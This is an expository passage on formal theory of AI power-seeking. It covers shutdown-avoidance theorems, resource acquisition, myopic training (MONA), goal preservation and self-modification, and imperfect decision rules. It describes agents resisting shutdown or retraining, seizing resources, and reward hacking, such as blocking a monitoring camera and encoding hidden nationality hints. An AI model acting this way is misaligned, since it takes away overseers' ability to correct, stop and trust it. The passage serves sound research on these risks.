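An optimal agent does not necessarily seek power, even though power helps it achieve its goals. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample, again with uniform rewards and γ = 1, in which going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. North is optimal for only 1/3 of goals, and northeast for 2/3.

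In a simple example, a lodge lies north of the agent's starting point and a crossroads lies northeast. At the lodge, the agent can stay forever or walk on to the crossroads. The crossroads leads to two villages, and the agent can stay forever in either one. From the lodge, the agent can reach three resting places, the lodge itself and both villages, so the lodge's POWER is 3/4. From the crossroads, it can reach only the two villages, so the POWER there is 2/3.

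The lodge has the highest reward of the three for 1/3 of goals, and the agent then goes north. For the other 2/3, one of the villages is best. The agent can still get there by way of the lodge, but it arrives one step later and spends the extra step somewhere with a lower reward. An agent that is almost undiscounted therefore goes straight to the crossroads. (The figures for γ = 1 describe what happens as γ approaches 1, which is why one wasted step can decide the matter.)

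POWER measures how well an agent could do on average from a state, while an action is optimal only if no other action is even slightly better. The two differ in this example because both routes lead to the villages. They match at a fork where two actions lead to entirely separate sets of long-run options and one set contains a copy of the other. For most goals, the action leading to the larger set is then optimal and also leads to more POWER. The shutdown example is such a fork, since the agent can't move between Off and A, B or C in either direction. Turner and colleagues think forks like this are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

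### The conjecture about taking resources

The theorem is about an agent that avoids a state it can't leave. Extrapolating from their results, Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment. The model has no separate representation of resources or of other agents, and they write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. They also caution that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

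In a variation on the shutdown example, an undiscounted agent can settle in any of five final states, but it can reach two of them only by first seizing a workshop that people are using. It can reach the other three with or without the workshop. If the rewards are independent and uniform, one of the first two states is best for 2/5 of goals, and the agent has to seize the workshop to reach it. For the other 3/5, it does equally well either way. By the definition above, "most" goals favour seizing the workshop, because some strictly favour it and none strictly favour leaving it alone. But in the ordinary sense, most goals give the agent no reason to seize it, and even a small lasting loss of reward from the conflict would make those goals favour leaving it alone.

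The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critique of arguments for AI risk. He observes that Turner and colleagues suggest the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources "without extended argument". He argues that keeping options open need not mean disempowering people. Citing Dmitri Gallow, he notes that disempowering humans might even close off options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. He also points out that more POWER only puts an agent in a better position to achieve its own goals, which might be to save the whales or benefit humanity. None of these points affects the shutdown theorem itself.

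In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his online post about the result, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) had already extended the approach to many non-optimal ways of making decisions.

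### An earlier model with resources

An earlier theorem about taking resources rests on different assumptions. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the universe into regions and give the agent a stock of resources to allocate among them. More resources make more actions available. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final state of each region, and it picks the plan with the highest utility.

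Suppose people live in a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan extracts resources from this region under two conditions. The agent must be able to recover whatever resources it uses in the extraction, and the extracted resources must let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without them. Their example of recovering resources is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it.

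A further theorem covers an agent that cares about the region to a limited extent. Suppose the agent can achieve a value of 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 110 with them. If the difference between the best and worst states of the region is worth 3 to the agent, every optimal plan still extracts resources there, but the theorem no longer applies if the difference is worth 15.

An agent that cares about a region may still harm its inhabitants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy universe made of bits, in which the agent can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy and spend a unit to flip another bit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible and gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives a region no weight, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, it destroys all of that region's bits or all but one. If it gives the region some weight, it turns the bits into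 1s or destroys them for energy, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, anyone in the region who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it.

In the model, the agent also trades with the people in a region as long as it gains more by trade than by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore expect a machine to cooperate if it isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but not if it could take what it wants.

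Turner and colleagues count goals, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach a conclusion about every agent that meets their conditions. But their result requires assuming, as Turner and colleagues do not, that useful resources exist, that the agent can take them at a net gain, and that its utility is a sum over separate regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's earlier model is also less suited to studying shutdown, because its agent stands outside the universe it acts on. They suggest representing the agent's death by a rule that removes all its effective actions once certain regions enter certain states, but they call such solutions somewhat ad hoc.

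## Agents that plan only a short way ahead

The agent in the power-seeking theorem is fully patient and finds the best plan however long it is. Real agents may plan only a short way ahead, either because they care less about distant rewards (a low discount factor) or because they can't work out what will happen many steps from now. Impatience and poor foresight have different effects, even when the agent's goal stays fixed and its choices stay coherent.

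### Why the shutdown theorem needs a patient agent

Turner and colleagues also prove results about impatient agents. Their Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states, and Proposition 6.9 compares how often two actions are optimal. Both hold at every discount factor from 0 to 1, but only if a swap of states matches the two sets of options step by step. With such a match, a reward three steps along one route corresponds to a reward three steps along the other, so discounting shrinks both equally. Turner and colleagues call such symmetries "hard-to-satisfy".

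The shutdown example has no such symmetry, but it gains one if the machine passes through an added powering-down state on its way to Off. Swapping that state with the junction, and Off with A, turns the route to Off into the route to A. By Proposition 6.9, most goals then favour continuing at any discount factor. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, the share that do is 67.5%. But if the useful outcomes were a hundred steps away, the proposition would apply only if shutdown also took a hundred steps.

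Theorem 6.13 covers many more environments because a fully patient agent gives no weight to the steps along the way, so only the long-run outcomes have to match. When γ is below 1, the early steps count and the proof no longer works.

The conclusion itself can then be false. In the original example with γ = 0.5 and the rewards −10, 0, 0.01, 0.9, 0.99 and 1, shutting down is better for 372 of the 720 goals in this orbit and continuing is better for 348. This agent gives the junction as much weight as everything after it, so continuing tends to be better only when the junction and a final state both have good rewards, while shutting down needs a good reward only at Off.

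### How much the tendency weakens

That orbit is unusual, and the average over many goals still favours continuing. The following calculation is an unpublished illustration. Suppose the agent spends d steps in a corridor that ends at the junction, then settles in A, B or C. The original example has d = 1. Each reward is again drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

Shutting down brings Off's reward at every step. Continuing brings a weighted average of the corridor's rewards, with a total weight of 1 − γ^d, and the best final reward, with a weight of γ^d. The corridor's rewards average 1/2 and the best of three final rewards averages 3/4. Since Off's reward is uniform, the chance that it falls below a number between 0 and 1 is equal to that number. The share of goals that favour continuing is therefore

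(1 − γ^d) × 1/2 + γ^d × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ^d/4.

Now suppose that instead of discounting, the agent counts the next h rewards equally and ignores all later ones. If h is at most d, it sees only the corridor, and the share is 1/2. If h is larger, it expects to spend h − d of the h steps in a final state, and the share is 1/2 + (h − d)/(4h).

| Agent | Share favouring continuing, d = 1 | Share favouring continuing, d = 10 |
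|---|---|---|
| Fully patient (γ = 1) | 75% | 75% |
| γ = 0.99 | 74.8% | 72.6% |
| γ = 0.9 | 72.5% | 58.7% |
| γ = 0.5 | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| γ = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Lookahead of 100 steps | 74.8% | 72.5% |
| Lookahead of 20 steps | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| Lookahead of 10 steps | 72.5% | 50% |

Adding more final states raises these shares. For a patient agent the share approaches 100%, but with γ = 0.9 and d = 10 it can't exceed about 67%, however many final states are added. Shutdown avoidance thus weakens as impatience grows, at a rate that depends on how far away the benefits of staying on are. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about trained agents likewise requires a high enough discount factor.

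Even at γ = 0, the agent prefers to continue under half of all goals, but only because those goals happen to give the next state along the corridor a higher reward than Off. Short-sightedness therefore removes the usual reason for avoiding shutdown, which is to do something later, but it doesn't ensure that the agent shuts down.

### Which positions count as powerful

Impatience also changes which states give an agent power. In 2022 Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI (not the Harris who criticized robustness analysis) computed POWER in *gridworlds*, simple environments in which an agent moves between square cells. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) credits the software he used, POWERplay, with making power-seeking incentives measurable and reproducible.

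In a maze with γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. Junctions had about the same POWER wherever they were in the maze. An agent this short-sighted chooses almost entirely by the reward in its next cell, so its POWER is close to the average of the best of k uniform rewards, which is k/(k + 1). At a dead end, the agent can stay or go back, so its POWER is about 2/3. In a corridor it has three choices and a POWER of about 3/4, and at a three-way junction it has four choices and a POWER of about 4/5.

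For the far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99), POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze. Edouard Harris compared two junctions with the same number of exits. The far corner was at least 10 steps from the first junction, while every cell was within 7 steps of the second. The two junctions had about equal POWER for the short-sighted agent, but the second had more for the far-sighted one. The same shift from many local centres to a few global ones appeared in an irregular gridworld of 220 cells.

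A position can also offer less power to an agent that looks further ahead. In the example from Turner and colleagues with two small regions, the agent can't stay in the upper corner on the left. With uniform rewards, its POWER in the lower corner there is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 at γ = 0 to 7/12 at γ = 1. In the lower corner on the right, where the agent can stay in either corner, POWER is 2/3 at every discount factor, so only an agent that looks beyond its next step has a reason to prefer the right.

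A short-sighted agent therefore still has convergent means, but they are nearby. It would gain from moving to the nearest junction, but little from a long campaign for money or influence. Edouard Harris suggested that several far-sighted agents might compete for the same few central cells. The maze computations had only one agent, so they don't test this.

### Training agents to be short-sighted

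If impatience weakens the incentive to resist shutdown, developers might want to train impatient agents, but most useful work involves steps whose benefits come only later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), which is meant to keep some foresight while removing the agent's own long-term incentives.

Ordinary *reinforcement learning* strengthens an action according to the rewards that follow it, including much later ones. MONA instead uses the action's immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Training therefore uses a discount factor of zero (γ = 0), and deliberate foresight comes from the overseer. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers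 would not want.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. It gains nothing from an action that keeps it running unless the overseer scores that action highly now. It can still gain from misleading the overseer about the action.

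Two of their three experiments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that were easy to pass. MONA produced a lower measured reward but better programs, as judged by separate, high-quality tests. In the second, the model had to summarize a loan application without giving the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, but MONA did not.

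The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is the closest to shutdown resistance. An agent in a gridworld earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 at each step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent can disable this stopping mechanism by pushing a box in front of the camera, and then collect the reward for two boxes. When training optimized only one step ahead, with accurate approval scores, the agent pushed in one box as intended. With a long enough horizon, it learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval scores noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

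These benefits depend on how the overseer determines the approval score. In one version of the loan experiment, a second, frozen model completed the task, and the approval score reflected its result. The model in training soon learned again to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, because hints that swayed the frozen model raised the score.

Another drawback of MONA is that, almost by definition, agents trained with it earn less measured reward than agents trained in the ordinary way. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Even so, an agent trained with MONA can outperform its overseer. If approval scores reflect how well an expert would do from each state, the agent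 does at least as well as that expert. Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless thought MONA was probably unnecessary for 2025 systems and did not recommend it for them.

A follow-up study, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), makes the loss of performance look harder to avoid. In the original project's published data for a neural network, ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time, while the agent trained using MONA with perfect approval never hacked and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced perfect approval with scores from simple classifiers trained on examples. The best run also had no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Heath's runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million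 in the original, and most settings were run only once.

Farquhar and colleagues also warn that a short horizon does not guarantee safety. They give a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. Similarly, an agent might take the first step of a harmful plan because that step happens to be rewarded immediately, and then discover the rest because it now falls within the agent's short horizon. They consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such plans.

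### Habits that need no planning

A system that doesn't plan at all can still avoid shutdown if training has rewarded that behaviour. For example, a policy stored as a table only looks up what to do in each state, but training with a long horizon can fill that table with a patient agent's best moves. So how far ahead training assigns credit is separate from how far ahead the system looks when it acts, and both differ from the length of the tasks it can complete.

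Another theorem in *MONA* shows that an agent trained with γ = 0 acts exactly like an optimal far-sighted one if the approval score equals the highest total reward obtainable from the next state. In the shutdown example, the γ = 0 agent would continue for about 75% of goals if the scores were based on the values of an almost perfectly patient agent. The protection in MONA therefore depends on the overseer giving low scores to steps towards power, not on short-sighted training alone.

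Long-term incentives can also enter training by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a game in which an agent plays each round against its own past self. Defecting gives a higher reward in the current round, while cooperating raises the reward in the next. An agent that gives future rewards no weight (γ = 0) should always defect, and agents trained with simple learning algorithms did. But agents could learn to cooperate when the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This selection favours learners that have improved their own future circumstances, even though no individual learner receives credit for doing so.

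Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action, sometimes failed the test too. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its earlier choices, solved the problem in this game but worked poorly in a simulation of news recommendation. The same kind of selection could favour agents that keep themselves running, although cooperating with one's future self is not power-seeking.

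### Spare resources against unforeseen events

The calculation for a limited lookahead assumed that the agent ignores whatever it can't foresee, but an agent with a distant goal has good reason to prepare for it. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, give the example of two people taking a bus to the airport, only one of whom has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. Similarly, a chess player who can't see how the game will end tries to control the centre of the board, because this helps against many possible replies. Levinstein and Rushing argue that capable agents will seek power in this sense, so that they can still reach their goals when something unexpected happens.

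The shutdown example can illustrate their argument. Suppose the corridor is ten steps long and the agent can see only five steps ahead, but it is fully patient. It knows the reward at Off and knows that three final states lie beyond the corridor, but not what their rewards are. The best of the three will be worth 3/4 on average, so the agent continues whenever Off is worth less than 3/4. It does so for 75% of goals, the same share as an agent that can see everything. Poor foresight therefore doesn't make shutdown avoidance less common if the agent still cares about the distant future.

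Poor foresight can even strengthen the incentive to gather resources. Suppose that catching the flight is worth 1, the bus breaks down on one trip in ten, and the effort of getting taxi money counts as a loss of 0.05. A traveller who can foresee breakdowns gets the money for only one trip in ten. A traveller who can't foresee them gets it every time, because a 10% chance of saving the trip is worth 0.1. But if the effort counts as a loss of 0.2, the second traveller never gets the money, while the first still does for one trip in ten. Poor foresight thus makes reserves more attractive when they are easy to get and less attractive when they are hard to get. It is therefore a stronger reason to keep some spare cash or computing power than to make a difficult attempt to seize control.

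Levinstein and Rushing also draw a limited conclusion, arguing that an agent's ability to cope with surprises need not lead to control over resources that matter to humanity. An AI calculating digits of pi might do better by supporting an economy that keeps making and improving computers than by seizing chip factories. They put the chance that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%. Their argument also requires that the agent can judge how easily a plan could fail and work backwards from its goal to what the plan needs. For example, an agent has no reason to carry taxi money if it never considers whether its bus might break down.

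## Agents whose goals change

The agents discussed so far differed in how far ahead they could see, but their goals never changed. A real system's goal may change, for instance when its developers retrain it. We can test how much the risk conclusions depend on fixed goals by returning to an agent that is fully patient, finds the best plan and chooses coherently, and letting only its goal change. The result depends on whether the agent expects the change and on which goal it uses to judge what happens afterwards.

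### Three kinds of change in the shutdown example

In the shutdown example, the agent either enters Off for good or continues to a junction that leads to A, B and C. Suppose that when the agent reaches the junction, there is a probability p that a new goal replaces its current one, with rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent then settles wherever the new goal gives the highest reward. The calculations that follow are unpublished illustrations.

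If the agent doesn't foresee the change, it plans as though it will keep its goal. It compares Off with the best of A, B and C, and it stays on for 3/4 of goals, as before. The change may ruin the plan, but it comes too late to affect the choice. If the agent later faces a similar choice with its new goal, it will again stay on for 3/4 of goals.

An agent that foresees the change and *disowns* it judges everything by the goal it has now, including what its later self will do. By that standard, a later self with a random new goal is equally likely to pick the best, middle or worst of the three final states. Suppose the rewards are 0.45 for Off, 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. With a fixed goal, the agent continues to A. With p = 0.4, continuing is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42, so it shuts down. Over all goals, the best of three final rewards averages 3/4 and a random one averages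 1/2. Off's reward is uniform, so the share of goals that favour continuing is again equal to the average value of continuing:

(1 − p) × 3/4 + p × 1/2 = 3/4 − p/4.

That is 65% at p = 0.4. At p = 1 it is 50%, and adding more final states doesn't raise it.

An agent that foresees the change and *endorses* it wants to satisfy whatever goal it has at the time. It expects a new goal's best final state to be worth 3/4, so the share is still (1 − p) × 3/4 + p × 3/4 = 3/4, but different goals make up that share. With the rewards above, continuing is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6. The agent would continue even if Off were worth 0.55, whereas an agent with a fixed goal would shut down. This calculation assumes that we can compare satisfaction of the old and new goals on a single scale.

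| Kind of change | Share favouring continuing, p = 0.4 | Share favouring continuing, p = 1 | Average gain the agent sees in blocking the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen | 75% | 75% | None |
| Foreseen and disowned | 65% | 50% | p/4 |
| Foreseen and endorsed | 75% | 75% | 0 |

The last column compares the value of the junction with and without the change. For the disowning agent with rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the change raises that value from 0.42 to 0.5, so the agent would accept a lasting loss of up to 0.08 per step to block the change. Averaged over all goals, the gain is p/4. If blocking requires no loss of reward, the share that favours continuing returns to 75%. The prospect of retraining therefore weakens the incentive to avoid shutdown and creates an incentive to avoid retraining. For the endorsing agent, the gains and losses cancel on average. It would still block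 the change if its present goal were unusually easy to satisfy, and welcome it if its prospects were poor.

A random new goal is a fairly mild threat. Tarsney mentions a worse one, in which an agent switches from maximizing the number of paperclips to minimizing it. If the new goal exactly reverses the old one, the later self picks the state that is worst under the present goal, with an average value of 1/4. The share of goals for which continuing is better is then 3/4 − p/2, so shutting down is better for most goals once p exceeds 1/2.

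Disowned change also breaks the power-seeking theorem's stricter claim that, in every orbit, continuing is better for at least as many goals as shutting down. Suppose the six states have rewards 0, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1. At p = 0.4, shutting down is better for 420 of the 720 goals in this orbit, compared with 180 when the goal is fixed. Nearly every outcome suits such an agent, so it mainly worries that a later self will head for the one bad state. Tarsney calls agents like this "easy to please" and notes that they particularly want protection against the worst outcomes. However small p is, moving the five high rewards close enough together produces an orbit where shutting down is better for most goals.

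These results assume that the agent can't bind its later self. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow contrasts two theories of planning in stages. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what its later self will choose and plans around it. A *resolute* agent picks the best overall plan and sticks to it, even if another action later looks better. If a resolute agent could hold to its plan through a change of goal, it would go to A regardless of its new goal. It would continue for 3/4 of goals and wouldn't need to protect the goal itself.

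### The argument that agents protect their goals

The gain of p/4 quantifies Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that an agent judging by its present goal will usually see a change of goal as bad. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to a paper by Totschnig, sets out two conditions for this argument. The agent must care only about maximizing its present utility function, and it must be intelligent enough to predict that an action will alter that function. The endorsing agent fails the first condition, and the agent that doesn't foresee the change fails the second.

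Gallow tested the claim for an ideally rational agent with randomly drawn desires. He found a bias towards preserving those desires, but no bias towards any of the other four means on Bostrom's list. He also found biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards choices that allow more choices later. An agent is biased towards an option, in his sense, if it picks that option more often than it would by choosing at random. The bias can be slight, and the agent may still pick the option less than half the time.

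Gallow also gives a case where changing a goal is the best way to serve it. An agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and its only goal is to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button changes its goal to pressing the right one as often as possible, and pressing the right button changes it back, so the agent can't act on either goal without losing it.

### The timing problem

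Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the goal-preservation argument. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, since it is supposed to apply to agents with any final goal, however pointless. They argue that an agent can abandon its goal without violating means-rationality.

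One of their examples, as simplified by a critic, concerns Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all that day but doesn't press the button, so on the second day she no longer has the goal and does no painting. The argument is that she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

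An obvious objection is that Marian acts irrationally on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. Southan et al. call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of something you will need. If Marian threw away her brushes, she would wake up still wanting a blue wall but unable to paint it. They make an exception for giving up the goal itself, because Marian will no longer have that goal when the wall goes unpainted, so she won't have failed at a goal she still has. This fits some philosophers' *wide-scope* reading of means-rationality, which forbids only having an end while refusing the means, so a person can comply by dropping the end.

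In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the critic replied that means-irrationality is not taking the necessary means to a goal, whether or not a failure follows. While Marian still wants a blue wall, she knows that keeping that goal is a necessary means to getting one. Another participant, Petr, put the objection in terms of utility. Suppose two actions each produce 10 paperclips, but the second also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that counts only the paperclips it makes in the next step is indifferent between them, but one that counts all the paperclips it will make over its lifetime has to reject the second. A further comment pointed out that planning just two steps ahead is normally enough to give an agent this incentive to keep its goal, unless the new goal would lead to the same second step.

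Southan replied that the argument doesn't depend on short-sightedness. An agent could foresee losing its goal and treat the goal's later failure as irrelevant. In his words, "goal abandonment does not dissatisfy anything". He also agreed that preserving a goal usually makes success more likely and is usually rational. He claimed only that abandoning it is not irrational, and said he was not predicting what any agent will do.

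That concession matters here because the arguments about AI risk are predictions. An agent built to pursue its present goal of maximizing paperclips over its lifetime will protect that goal whether or not rationality requires it to. One participant argued that developers are likely to build agents of this kind because humans are roughly like this, current AI systems seem to be a bit like it too, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that aren't. Southan found this plausible, but noted that the argument covers only the systems people are likely to build and relies on more assumptions than a thesis about every rational agent.

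Even an agent that reasons as Southan describes may avoid shutdown. In the shutdown example, suppose the agent ignores every future in which it no longer has its goal. It then compares Off with the best of A, B and C, avoids shutdown for 3/4 of goals, and gives up nothing to prevent its goal from changing. If the timing argument is right about such an agent, goal protection is no longer a convergent means, but self-preservation remains as strong as for an agent with a fixed goal.

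### Which ways of valuing the future preserve a goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves theorems about the design of agents that can change their own goals. In one version of the model, the agent chooses at each step both an action and the utility function it will have at the next step. It can make any change at any time, a deliberate overstatement of what real systems could do. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later utility. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways for the agent to value the future.

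An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function and assumes that it will keep choosing actions as it does now. Changing itself doesn't affect the value it calculates, so it may modify itself by accident and perform badly afterwards. This agent corresponds to the one that doesn't foresee the change.

A *realistic* agent (the disowning agent) also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts how a changed version of itself would act. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal by this standard, it will keep acting optimally by its original utility function under every policy it later adopts. Hibbard had earlier showed only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. The new theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily. It allows harmless changes, such as rewriting code to run faster, and applies only to situations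 the agent actually reaches.

A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. Its optimal choice is to adopt a utility function that gives every situation the maximum value of 1. This agent resembles the endorsing agent in the shutdown example, except that it chooses its new goal.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that sends its moves as text and receives a reward for winning. A bug lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic program sends the command, and winning at chess no longer affects its utility. The realistic program predicts that it would win fewer games after the change, so it leaves its utility function alone. The theorem doesn't cover interference with the agent's inputs, so the realistic program might still tamper with the chessboard program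 to receive the reward without winning.

Goal preservation therefore requires an agent that not only pursues its goal well but also foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present goal. The theorem also covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, since the model leaves out changes made by anyone else. Everitt and colleagues do expect a realistic agent to resist designers who try to correct a badly specified goal. This follows from the same reasoning as the gain of p/4, but only if the agent can do something to stop the designers. Everitt and colleagues also warn that if designers intend the utility function to improve as the agent learns, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

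They leave open whether a hedonistic agent would resist shutdown. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its easy utility, and in a milder one, it doesn't mind being switched off. Both can happen in the shutdown example. If the agent can choose a new goal only at the junction, continuing is worth 1, so it continues for practically every goal and the tendency to avoid shutdown grows stronger. If it can rewrite its goal at the start, it can also give Off a reward of 1 and then has no reason to prefer either option.

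### Open options and future tastes

Economists have studied a milder form of endorsed change, in which people don't know what they will want later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who first chooses a set of options, such as a restaurant's menu, and later picks one item from it. The person has a *preference for flexibility* if they consider every set at least as good as any of its subsets. They may also consider two sets together strictly better than either alone. A diner with fixed, known tastes would never strictly prefer the combined menu to both of the separate ones, since it is only as good as the better of the two.

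Sadowski writes Kreps's representation of these preferences as

V(A) = Σ μ(s) × max u_s(x).

Here A is the menu and s is a possible future taste, with probability μ(s). The term u_s(x) is how much a person with that taste would like item x, and the maximum is over the items on the menu. The formula finds the best item for each taste and averages their values. Suppose a diner is equally likely to want fish or chicken, and values the one they want at 1 and the other at 0. A menu with only one of the two is worth 0.5, and a menu with both is worth 1. The same formula works for an agent that is unsure what its one fixed goal is, if s stands for a possible goal.

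In the shutdown example, suppose A is the best final state under the agent's present goal, and someone offers to close the routes to B and C. An agent with a fixed goal loses nothing by accepting. If an endorsing agent accepts and its goal later changes, it will be left with A, which is worth 1/2 on average under the new goal, while the best of the three states would be worth 3/4 on average. Uncertainty about its future goal therefore makes keeping B and C open worth p/4 to the endorsing agent, or 0.1 at p = 0.4.

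The disowning agent, by contrast, has a reason to close the routes to B and C. If A is the only state left, its later self will go there whatever that self wants. Closing the routes therefore protects the present goal just as well as blocking the change would, and is worth the same p/4 on average. A dieter who keeps no biscuits in the house does the same thing. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's theory to cover people who sometimes prefer such commitment. Closing those routes cuts the agent's POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, from 3/4 to 1/2 at the junction. An agent that expects to lose its goal can therefore have a reason to give up power that its later self could use.

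Preferences over menus show what an agent expects of itself, but those expectations can be wrong. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, compare a person's choice of menu with the choices the person later makes from it. They work out when the person has correctly anticipated their own future choices, and when the person has completely overlooked a taste that later appears. The same comparison would separate foreseen from unforeseen change in an artificial agent, given records of which options it kept open and what it later chose. An agent that closed the routes to B and C and later tried to reach B would have either overlooked the change or foreseen it and disowned it. An observer would also need to know whether the agent had been willing to give anything up to close those routes, since only an agent that disowned the change gains by closing them.

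## Agents that choose imperfectly

The agents in the last section could lose their goals, but they always picked the best option by whichever goal they were using. Real agents make mistakes, settle for something good enough or choose partly at random. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) keep the utility function but don't require the agent to maximize it. They prove that many imperfect ways of choosing still favour survival for most utility functions, in the same sense of "most" as before.

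### Three endings in Pac-Man

Their running example reduces Pac-Man to three final outcomes. The player either dies to a nearby ghost or escapes and ends up with a cherry or an apple. A utility function gives these outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so the orbit contains six functions. Death is worth 10 in two of them, 5 in two and 0 in two.

An optimal agent dies only when death is worth 10. Turner and Tadepalli's Proposition A.11 also covers several other rules:

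- An *anti-optimal* agent picks the worst outcome.
- A *Boltzmann-rational* agent picks each outcome with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the outcome's value and T is a "temperature". At a low temperature it nearly always picks the best outcome, and at a high one it picks almost at random.
- A *best-of-k* agent draws k outcomes at random and takes the best of them.
- A *satisficer* picks at random among all the outcomes that reach some threshold. Herbert Simon described this kind of choice in 1956.
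- A *quantilizer* picks at random from the top fraction of its options, such as the top half. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016 as a safer alternative to a maximizer.

The table gives each agent's chance of survival. Turner and Tadepalli tabulate the optimal, anti-optimal, Boltzmann and satisficing agents, and the other rows follow from the definitions. The best-of-2 agent may draw the same outcome twice.

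| Rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Anti-optimal | 100% | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | Almost 100% | 66.7% |
| Best of 2 | 44.4% | 66.7% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Quantilizer, top half | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Random choice | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
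| Always picks death | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The satisficer is more likely to survive than to die under only two of the six functions, and equally likely to do either under the other four. This result still meets the definition of "most", because ties don't count and no function makes death more likely.

### Why the average is always two-thirds

Every rule in the table except the last treats outcomes symmetrically, meaning that the chance of picking an outcome depends only on its value. Suppose such a rule picks the outcome worth 10 with probability a, the one worth 5 with probability b and the one worth 0 with probability c. The agent has to pick one of them, so a + b + c = 1. Across the six functions, death has each value equally often, so the average chance of death is (a + b + c)/3 = 1/3. The average chance of survival is therefore 2/3, however well or badly the agent chooses.

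When there is only one way to die, death is more likely than survival only if the agent picks it more than half the time. An agent can pick at most one of the three values more than half the time, so death can be more likely than survival in at most two of the six functions.

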